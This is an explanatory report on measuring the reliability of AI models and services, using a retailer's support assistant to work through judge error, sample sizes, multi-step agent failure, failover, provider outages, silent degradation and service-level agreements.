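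Real judges can be much less accurate than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. That rate of false matches may be acceptable when matches are common, but it is about eight times the failure rate the retailer wants to measure.

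In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a set of film recommendations were below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The set had only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when c − w is small, that is, when the judge flags bad answers only slightly more often than good ones.

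The retailer can remove the false alarms by having staff review every flagged conversation. In a month, the judge would flag about 1,316 conversations and staff would confirm about 320 as failures. Dividing 320 by the catch rate, c, of 0.8 gives an estimate of 400 failures, or 0.4 percent of conversations. This takes less work than checking a random sample of 3,000 conversations and doesn't depend on w. It does depend on c, though, and such a sample would contain only about a dozen bad answers from which to estimate c. Past complaints could supply more bad answers, but they leave out errors that customers didn't notice, which the judge may also miss.

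### Other ways the estimate can go wrong

The bounds so far assume independent conversations. If the 3,000 conversations come from 600 customers with five each, and one customer's conversations tend to go right or wrong together, they count for fewer. A common approximation for groups of m conversations with correlation ρ is

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If each customer has five conversations and the correlation between them is 0.5, the 3,000 conversations provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If no failures were observed, the upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

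Repeating the same test question creates an extreme version of this problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to read the hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times each. The 267 valid results therefore covered only nine chemicals. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Treating every run as independent put the upper end of its estimated failure rate at 3.6 percent, while counting each chemical once put it at 33.5 percent.

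Repetition is still useful for measuring how much the answers vary. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a low-cost model on airline customer-service tasks. The model succeeded 29.6 percent of the time on a single run, but it succeeded in all five runs on only 8.0 percent of tasks. An operator who tried each task once could not tell reliable successes from lucky ones.

The error rate also depends on how questions are worded. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Current models are far more robust, but they still fail on particular versions of a question. Among the 12 best models in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 61 to 85 percent of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. A tester who tried one version of each question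 would have missed many of these failures. Rewriting test questions in many ways helps to find them, but to estimate an error rate, the retailer needs the wordings its customers use, in the proportions they use them, which a random sample of real conversations provides.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Of the retailer's 12 failures, 11 might be wrong opening hours and one a false statement about which cleaning products are safe to mix. The retailer should estimate the rate of serious failures separately, though the estimate will be much less precise. One serious failure in 3,000 conversations gives a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

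Finally, the system may change during or after the test. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of their results. An operator who calls a model by a general name may not notice such a switch. The operator should use a dated version where the provider offers one, record the prompt and settings with the results, and repeat the test when the version, prompt or settings change.

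### Errors over many steps

Agents have more chances to fail because they carry out tasks in many steps. If each step fails independently with probability ε and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes a task of T steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. An agent with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 90 percent chance of completing 10 steps and a 37 percent chance of completing 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks at the same relationship from the other direction. The longest task an agent can complete with probability s is

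H = ln s / ln(1 − ε).

The task length H at which the system has an even chance of success is about 69 steps when the per-step error rate ε is 1 percent, and about 693 steps when ε is 0.1 percent. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, average success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1 percent on very long ones. For Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33 percent success on long tasks, but its actual rate was 22 percent. The paper attributes the faster-than-predicted decline to errors that make later errors more likely. But GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first part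 of the task in 1 percent of short runs and 25 percent of very long ones, which suggests that the longer tasks were also harder from the start.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that assuming errors are independent is a useful baseline, but not an established law. Long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of what is at stake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run in which only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so errors may cause a long run rather than result from it. The retailer should therefore test complete tasks, such as processing a return from the first message to the payment, and record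 every action that has an outside effect, because a final message that reads "refund complete" isn't enough evidence that the refund was made.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than the success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

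Their measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all five scores 1, but so does one that fails all five, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. Consistency was low across the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Small differences in how servers carry out and group calculations can still change the output.

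Reliability by these measures improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Agents handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to reworded instructions. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong reference answers. An operator's own tests can contain the same kind of error, so the operator should have someone check the expected answers before attributing a failure to the agent.

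### When retries and voting help

Retrying a failed task is very effective if failures are independent and the software detects all of them. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time would then fail three times in a row on only one task in 1,000.

Many failures go undetected, however. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and makes the agent try again after every rejection. If the agent is right on 90 percent of tries, another 2 percent of tries produce a wrong result that the checker misses. At least 2/92 of the accepted results, or about 2.2 percent, will then be wrong, however many retries the retailer allows. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that when the airline agent broke a policy, no tool reported an error, so nothing triggered a retry. It recommends a fixed rule that blocks the forbidden action on every run. Retries can also do damage,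 because a second attempt may pay a refund again if the first attempt paid it but failed to report it.

Failures may also repeat. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, with the names and numbers changed. In one problem, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Taking the most common of many answers removed the random errors but not systematic ones like these.

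Using different models should help more, but the same inputs are often difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini explained this for programs written by separate teams to the same specification. Suppose 10 percent of questions are hard, and each of two models fails on 10 percent of those but never on an easy one. Each model then fails on 1 percent of all questions. If their failures were independent across all questions, both would fail on 0.01 percent. If their failures are independent only among the hard questions, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is ten times as often.

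A vote also depends on the quality of the voters and on the software that counts the votes. In the chemical study, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs and a small version of Qwen failed in 30. The majority vote was wrong once in 90 runs, so it protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure rate of the whole arrangement as

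v + (1 − v)·Φ,

where v is the chance that the vote-counting step fails and Φ is the chance that too many models fail together. Adding models can lower Φ but not v. If the counting step failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

An AI system can complete a very long task if software corrects its errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided its task into the smallest possible steps and applied error correction to each. Without correction, a system would need an error rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps. The approach suits tasks that people can divide into small steps in advance, which is harder to do with a conversation with an upset customer.

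### How high a reliability can testing show?

The rule p ≤ 3/n also gives the number of failure-free tests needed to support a stronger claim. The last column of the table applies if the retailer checks all 100,000 of its monthly conversations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free conversations needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 9 days |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 months |
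| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2,500 years |

Aircraft engineers met this limit decades ago, because their requirement for critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident someone with no prior knowledge of a program could be after it had run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

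t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it fails within the next 1,000. An operator would need to observe a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before expecting an even chance that the program lasts another billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and still 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

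Good engineering methods provide limited additional evidence. If a company's method has met its reliability target on all n previous products, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92 percent, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A support assistant partly fits, since the retailer can replay a month of conversations in hours. Checking the answers is slower. The retailer can test millions of made-up cases if a program can calculate the right refund from the order database. But if a person has to decide whether a reply was misleading, 300,000 checks at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours.

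Testers can also use fewer cases by oversampling those likely to fail and then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance, a method called importance sampling. Suppose orders with vouchers make up 1 percent of the retailer's conversations but cause most of the failures. The retailer can make them half of its test sample and give each failure among them a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Kim and colleagues used a similar method that learns where failures occur and needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. It could distinguish two models that both scored above 99.9 percent, with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

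Those savings depended on mathematics problems with known answers and a fixed list of things to vary, and there is no such list for customers' messages. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of conversation that is missing from the test sample. For a failure that must almost never happen, such as paying out an unlimited sum, the retailer needs a hard limit like the payment gate, whose guarantee doesn't depend on observing billions of conversations.

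### Why a low average doesn't protect against attackers

A low PFD is not evidence of security, because an attacker doesn't follow the operational profile. In the formula, the attacker replaces P(x) with a profile that puts all the weight on the worst x.

More tests with ordinary customers only measure the average error rate more precisely. Zhao therefore asks for separate evidence of security, including a threat model, adversarial testing and reasoning about the worst case.

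## How often are AI services down or degraded?

The error rates from an operator's own tests apply only to conversations that the assistant answers. Testing the retailer's assistant's replies could not have predicted the provider's Tuesday outage, when the assistant answered nobody for five hours. Providers publish many of the available statistics on outages, but the same month can look good or bad depending on what counts as downtime.

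### What an availability percentage means

Time-based availability divides the time a service works by the length of the period, and request-based availability divides successful requests by all requests.

| Availability | Downtime in a 30-day month | Failures in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 500 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 100 |
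| 99.99% | 4 minutes | 10 |

The time-based and request-based measures agree if requests arrive evenly and every outage stops all of them, but this is rare. The retailer's five-hour outage gives a time-based figure of 99.3 percent for the month. If the outage happens on a Tuesday afternoon, when customers start 300 conversations an hour, about twice the monthly average, the retailer misses 1,500 of its 100,000 conversations, and the request-based figure is 98.5 percent. A partial failure can make the time-based figure the lower one. If one request in five fails for ten hours and the operator counts all ten as downtime, the time-based figure is 98.6 percent, but about 99.7 percent of requests succeed.

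Counting requests can also misstate how bad an outage was. A customer who can't log in sends no request, so the total leaves out her failure. Software that resends each failed request five times makes an outage look worse than it was.

Published availability figures are also averages over customers. OpenAI (2026) says on its status page that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that a single customer's availability may differ. If 1 percent of customers had 99 percent availability and the rest had no downtime, the average would be 99.99 percent.

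### How status pages count

Most providers publish their availability on a status page, where staff post incidents and label each part of the service as working, degraded or down. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains the calculation in the software that Anthropic uses for its page:

downtime = minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage.

Degraded performance, such as slow responses, doesn't count at all. Staff can also edit the history, which lets them correct mistakes but makes the record depend on their judgement. Atlassian tells its customers that the display can serve as a sales tool.

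GitHub uses the same weights for its own services, so a one-hour partial outage counts as 18 minutes. The software behind OpenAI's page counts partial outages in full but, like Atlassian's, excludes degraded performance. To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose a provider has 5 hours of major outage, 20 hours of partial outage and 40 hours of degraded performance in 90 days.

| Rule | Downtime counted | Availability |
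|---|---|---|
| Partial outages at 30 percent, degraded performance ignored | 11 hours | 99.5% |
| Partial outages in full, degraded performance ignored | 25 hours | 98.8% |
| Everything in full | 65 hours | 97.0% |

The published percentage therefore depends heavily on the label that staff choose. On 11 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) announced an investigation into "an outage for logins" under the label "Degraded performance". Unless staff later changed the label, the incident did not affect the percentage.

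Providers can also report an incident under a different heading. GitHub now lists failures of the models behind its Copilot coding assistant under "Copilot AI Model Providers" instead of "Copilot". This is sensible because many Copilot users can switch to another model. But an operator whose prompts work well with only one model loses the service when that model fails, even if the Copilot figure doesn't show an outage.

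### Published figures for 2026

*As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports an availability of about 99.05 percent for the Claude API, through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's models, over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute considers substandard for enterprise services. The figure comes from Anthropic's own status data. Status pages usually count a partial outage as shorter than it was. If Anthropic's page did this, and all the disruption was partial, the disruption actually lasted about 68 hours.

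Later figures from Anthropic (2026) were better. The table converts them, and OpenAI's, into downtime per month.

| Service | Period | Availability | Downtime per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 8.5 hours |
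| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |

The three periods for the Claude API overlap, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than three separate periods would be. The gap between the two companies is large, but their figures cover different months, and OpenAI's figures combine twelve components under each heading.

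User reports provide a check that doesn't depend on the provider. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The reports cover 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a high-signal disruption for a service if reports exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

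This measure partly reflects growth in the number of users. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowers its median. As Claude gained users, a day could pass the threshold with a much smaller share of them reporting problems. ChatGPT had only two high-signal days in the first quarter of 2026, although it accounts for four of the five largest days in the study, including one with about 68,000 reports. The increase from 6 to 51 is therefore good evidence that more people noticed disruptions, but weaker evidence that the services failed eight times as often.

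### Figures for autumn 2026

The Anthropic incident log for 3 to 16 November lists four disruptions that affected the API or its newest models. They lasted 14 minutes, 4 minutes, about two and a half hours and 73 minutes. Availability for the two weeks was about 98.8 percent if the disruptions are counted as full downtime, or 99.6 percent if they are weighted at 30 percent. Most were periods of elevated errors in which some requests still succeeded, so availability measured by requests was probably higher than 98.8 percent. Two weeks is too short to show a trend.

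After the longest of these disruptions, on 13 November, API errors returned to normal before everything else did. Scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and some never ran. An agent that processes returns overnight could miss a batch even if the outage ended before staff arrived.

IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours 24 minutes that day. If all of that time counted as downtime, it would equal the downtime that 99.9 percent uptime allows over six months. But the most severe status the tracker recorded was that some users had problems, so many conversations may have continued normally.

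Independent trackers can also overstate downtime. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* (2026) gave Claude 85.33 percent uptime over the 90 days to 23 October, or about 317 hours of downtime. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) found an open Anthropic incident in 16 percent of the hours in September and 28 percent of those in October up to the 25th. Its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) found 6 and 10 percent for OpenAI's API. An open incident may concern a feature that few customers use. In October, one incident on Anthropic's developer console stayed open for more than six days, which probably explains most of the 165 hours with an open Anthropic incident that Pingoru counted that month.

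IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) shows how a small fault can produce a long total. It lists a single 115-hour incident, whose official title describes a problem signing up with an Apple account on the iPhone app. Other faults, including the 73 minutes of model errors, occurred before the tracker closed the incident. The retailer reaches the model through the API, so the model errors mattered to it, unlike the sign-up fault.

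### A registry of 709 disruptions

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) applied one set of rules to many vendors. The registry covers January 2025 to October 2026 and draws on status pages, engineers' reports, archived pages, other trackers and news. Wu merged duplicates, such as 35 hourly tickets that the Chinese company Moonshot opened during one outage. For the 17 vendors that train and serve their own models, Wu then selected disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours.

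| Vendors | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Nine Chinese vendors | 96 | 286 | 3.0 hours |
| Six other vendors | 135 | 575 | 4.3 hours |
| All 17 | 709 | 2,587 | 3.6 hours |

OpenAI's 887 hours of disruption are about 5.5 percent of the period, and Anthropic's 838 hours are about 5.2 percent. OpenAI's 99.99 percent figure implies far less disruption, but both figures can be accurate because Wu counted the full length of each disruption, including those that affected only one product or a fraction of requests. The count also depends on how readily each vendor reports its problems, so the low total for the nine Chinese vendors may reflect less reporting on their status pages.

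Only about 5 percent of vendors' reports give a cause. Of the disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent came from a cloud company or other supplier, 20 percent from new software or changed settings, and 19 percent from too little capacity. Software bugs accounted for 15 percent and network routing for 14 percent. Vendors may be more willing to name a supplier's mistake than their own, so these shares are rough.

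How much an outage matters depends on where the operator uses the model. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of cryptocurrency traders in Wu's study who released new trading programs fell by about a third. Programs they had already released kept trading, because those programs don't call a language model while running. Wu also cites research in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept most of the speed they had gained when it went down. The retailer's assistant can't reply during an outage, because it needs the model for every reply.

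### Services that depend on each other

The retailer's assistant works only if the provider's model, the order database and the website all work. If their availabilities are 99, 99.9 and 99.9 percent and they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is

0.99 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.988.

The assistant is then down for about 8.6 hours a month, compared with 7.2 hours for the model alone. If the retailer adds a safety filter that is up 99.5 percent of the time and fails closed, the assistant's availability drops to 98.3 percent, or about 12 hours of downtime a month.

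An AI service can also fail because of a problem at its supplier's supplier. Anthropic offers a connector that lets Claude read mail and calendars in Microsoft 365. On 12 and 13 November 2026, many requests to it failed for more than 24 hours because of an incident at Microsoft. An internal assistant using the connector to summarise complaints from an inbox would have been nearly useless, even while the model was responding normally.

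### Two providers and the downtime they share

An operator can raise availability by sending requests to a second provider when the first one fails (failover). If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. Failover therefore raises availability from 99 to 99.99 percent and cuts downtime from about 7 hours a month to about 4 minutes.

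Independence is a strong assumption. Two AI companies may rent servers from the same cloud company or depend on the same network, and one fault there could stop both. A fault that disables several components meant to back each other up is a common-cause failure. Let u be the share of time each provider is down and β the part of that downtime that has a common cause. Then

share of time both are down = βu + ((1 − β)u)².

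With u = 1 percent and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 percent plus about 0.008 percent, so availability is 99.89 percent. The retailer loses about 47 minutes a month, more than ten times as much as if the providers failed independently, although only a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause. A third provider would raise availability only to 99.90 percent if the same fault stopped all three.

The switching software can also fail. If it works 99.9 percent of the time, total availability falls from 99.89 to 99.79 percent, which is still much better than 99 percent.

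The study of Downdetector reports found that users of AI products noticed two failures of shared infrastructure, one in an Amazon Web Services database system on 20 October 2025 and one at Microsoft Azure nine days later. An operator can at least ask each provider which cloud company and region handle its requests. It should also check its own systems, because a login system or internet connection used to reach two providers is also a shared point of failure.

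### Was 3 September 2026 a coincidence?

CircleID reports that on 3 September 2026, errors on several Claude models began at about 13:23 UTC, xAI's Grok failed at 13:30, and problems with OpenAI's ChatGPT started shortly before 15:00. An Anthropic spokesperson called the Claude disruption an "infrastructure issue" but didn't name an outside supplier. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed it. Schoon reported that most services were recovering by 15:49, though two Claude models still had problems.

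Whether such an overlap is surprising depends on how one counts downtime. Suppose three providers fail independently and each is down 1 percent of the time. All three would be down together for about one hour every 114 years. If each is disrupted in some way 5 percent of the time, roughly what Wu's totals suggest for OpenAI and Anthropic, all three would be disrupted together for about one hour a year. The September incidents were broader than most entries in Wu's registry, so the true odds probably lie between these two figures. Either chance or a shared dependency that doesn't appear on public status pages could therefore reasonably explain the overlap.

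Providers could also have outages at the same time without sharing any equipment. Their traffic peaks during the same working hours, and many customers would switch to a competitor when one service fails. Nobody has shown that either effect played a part that day, but an operator should allow for both when choosing β. With so little evidence, calculating availability for several values of β is safer than relying on one.

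### What failover loses

A service can stay up and still lose the context of a customer's conversation. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a voice assistant whose provider failed for eleven seconds. The software passed the caller's next sentence to a second provider, which returned a normal reply, and every monitor showed a healthy system. But the second model had received none of the earlier conversation, so the caller had to start again.

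In one test, researchers put a fact, such as an invented name or a date, early in a conversation, forced a failure, and then asked about the fact. Across 750 failures, a system that forwarded the whole conversation kept the context 99.2 percent of the time, while one that forwarded only the last message almost never did.

That result is near zero because the test never gave the model the name it was asked to recall. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells software for switching between providers, present the last-message design as the industry standard. But they also describe a popular competing product as forwarding the identical request, which with many model interfaces already contains the full conversation. The risk is greatest for operators who let the provider store the conversation, since an outage can make the only copy unreachable. The retailer can avoid this by keeping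 its own copy.

The experiment exposed two further problems when 100 conversations failed over at once. Simultaneous switches corrupted records that the conversations shared. The software also retried the backup provider at fixed intervals, repeatedly exceeding the provider's request limit until it locked everyone out. Pandey and Singh solved the retry problem with exponential backoff and jitter, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay so that the retries don't arrive together. An operator should check the backup's request limit in advance, because a limit meant for occasional tests is too low for a full afternoon's traffic.

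Failover also changes the model, so the retailer has to test and calibrate the second model separately. The retailer needs permission to send customers' conversations to that model. If the outage interrupts an agent during a refund, the second model has to check the payment records before it retries the refund.

### Same model name, different service

A service can respond to every request and still get worse. This is easiest to observe with open-weight models, which anyone can run, because many companies host the same model.

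*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined hosted copies of AI models between October and December 2025. Some models were available from 23 companies. The hosts charged similar list prices but differed more in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. In one comparison, choosing among hosts nearly doubled the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 compared with the developer's own service. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the answers were equally good.

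Differences in error reporting directly affect availability figures. Web services return a numeric status code with each response, and 200 means success. Li and colleagues found that hosts could return the wrong code, an empty error message, or an error partway through a reply sent in pieces. In that last case, the customer's software may already have received a 200, so an operator that measures availability by counting codes would record a success even though the reply was incomplete.

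A host may change the answers themselves by running the model with less precise numbers to save memory (quantization), using different software, or substituting a cheaper model under the same name. Some of these changes are ordinary engineering choices, while others may break a contract. A customer who sees only the text often can't tell which has happened.

Developers' own services can degrade too. StatusGator, a tracker, lists an incident in which some users of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, got less intelligent answers, malformed responses and faulty tool calls after Anthropic introduced new serving software. Anthropic withdrew the software for that model. The tracker lists the incident as minor and lasting 9 hours 10 minutes. If Anthropic classed it as degraded performance, it did not reduce the published uptime.

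Other cases remain disputed. In spring 2026, some developers thought Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse and accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. Users' impressions alone can't settle such a dispute, because people notice failures more once they suspect a decline, and they may also have started giving the model harder tasks.

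### Detecting a decline with fixed prompts

An operator can collect better evidence by asking the same questions every day. The retailer could choose 200 questions with one right answer each, such as the refund due on a made-up order, and send them by the same route and with the same settings as customers' messages. A program would check the answers and record response times, malformed replies and replies that stop early. At the one cent per conversation assumed earlier, this would cost about $2 a day.

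The retailer then needs a rule for telling a decline from bad luck. Suppose the assistant normally fails 5 percent of the questions, or 10 a day, and each question is equally likely to fail. An alarm that goes off at 18 failures in a day will do so by chance about once in 80 days. If the failure rate doubles to 10 percent, the alarm has about a 70 percent chance of going off on the first day and over a 90 percent chance of going off within two days.

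Fixed questions can detect smaller changes than this calculation suggests. If the same ten questions fail every day and the other 190 always pass, even one new failure is worth investigating. With a fresh random sample each day, one extra failure would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Estimating the error rate still requires random samples of real conversations.

Intermittent faults are harder to detect. If 2 percent of requests reach a faulty server that gets half of them wrong, the overall failure rate rises from 5 to 5.9 percent, or from 10 failures a day to about 12. The retailer would hardly notice this on any one day, but over a month it would see about 354 failures instead of 300, far more than chance would usually produce. An agent would be affected sooner, because a task with 50 model calls has a 64 percent chance of reaching the faulty server at least once.

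Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, developed a more sensitive test for hosted open-weight models. It sends each prompt many times and compares the mix of answers with that of a trusted copy. If the trusted copy gives answer i with probability pᵢ and the hosted copy gives it a share qᵢ of the time, the difference is

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero when the two mixes are identical. Suppose the trusted copy answers "14 days" 90 percent of the time, "30 days" 8 percent and something else 2 percent. If 100 answers from the hosted copy divide 80, 17 and 3, then D is about 0.046. Even an identical copy would average about 0.01 with 100 answers, because of random variation, so Wu and colleagues estimate this baseline by simulation and subtract it. They then average the result over all prompts.

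An average can miss a host whose output usually matches the trusted copy's but occasionally differs greatly. Wu and colleagues therefore also had each host write 20 long passages, measured how unlikely the trusted copy was to produce each one, and examined the most extreme passages separately. Across seven hosted services, neither measure had much connection with scores on a test of difficult science questions. But for services whose extreme passages deviated strongly, success on long command-line tasks fell as the tasks required more model output. An intermittent fault would produce this pattern, but seven services are too few to establish the cause.

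The method needs a trusted copy of the model that exposes token probabilities, which an operator may not have for a closed model. The retailer can still compare this week's answers with its records from a week when the assistant worked well. That comparison shows whether the answers changed, but not why, since a new model version, different serving software or an edited prompt could each cause the same change.

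A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions and send only those to a good copy of the model. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays this, because the host sees them each time it is tested. The retailer can make the questions harder to recognise by sending them at irregular times, wording them like customers' messages, and replacing some every month while keeping enough old ones for comparison.

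## What do providers promise, and who pays for a wrong answer?

The retailer may have no claim to compensation even if its daily tests show that a provider's service has got worse. Providers accept definite duties to protect customers' data, and some pay a credit when the service is down for too long. But the standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim any promise that the answers are true.

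### What consumers accept

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that consumers in the European Union accept when they use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat. They used copies of 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025. Two people separately reviewed each service's terms using the same list of questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle their differences.

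None of the six services gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying users. All six companies could change the service without notice, but gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. They made users solely responsible for the outputs and for any complaint from a third party.

The study excluded enterprise contracts, so it doesn't show what a business like the retailer gets.

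### How business contracts define downtime

Promises vary by provider. Anthropic's *Service tiers* lists only "best-effort availability" for the standard tier of the Claude API. Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, which targets 99.5 percent uptime, but still provides it to customers who had already committed to it.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9 percent uptime to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance, but publishes neither a definition of downtime nor the size of any credit. The minimum purchase is 30 days, which costs $3,000 per unit of capacity for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and $22,500 for GPT-5.5. The retailer's whole model bill is $1,050 a month. For other customers, OpenAI's *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* still stated in October 2026 that the company "will be publishing SLAs" (service-level agreements).

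The large cloud companies publish full service level agreements. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services sells access to models from several developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* covers Google's own models, and Microsoft (2025) covers the models on its Azure AI Foundry service in a general agreement.

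| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly uptime | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some short-lived models | 99.9% |
| What lowers it | Requests that return error code 500, averaged over five-minute intervals | Periods of at least five minutes with more than 5% errors | Requests that return a server error, averaged over minutes |
| Credit, as a share of the monthly fee | 10%; 25% below 99% uptime; 100% below 95% | 10%; 25% below 99%; 50% below 95% | 10%; 25% below 99% |
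| Some exclusions | A model that crashes repeatedly | Requests that use Google Search | Slow responses; announced maintenance |
| Deadline for a claim | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 30 days after becoming eligible | 60 days after the incident |

The definitions can matter more than the percentages. In the earlier example of a partial failure, one request in five failed for ten hours. Google Cloud would count all ten hours as downtime and owe a 25 percent credit, while AWS and Microsoft would count only the failed fifth and owe 10 percent. If 4 percent of requests failed all month, Google Cloud would count no downtime, because the error rate never exceeds 5 percent, while the other two would owe 25 percent. Google Cloud would also count no downtime for a hundred separate four-minute outages.

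Failover to another provider can leave a customer without evidence for a claim. AWS counts an interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available, and Microsoft does the same for each minute. If the retailer's software switches to a second provider as soon as the first one fails, the first provider's outage is therefore not counted. Sending the first provider a few test requests every minute would keep the outage on record, and the retailer needs the logs anyway, because AWS and Google Cloud require them with a claim.

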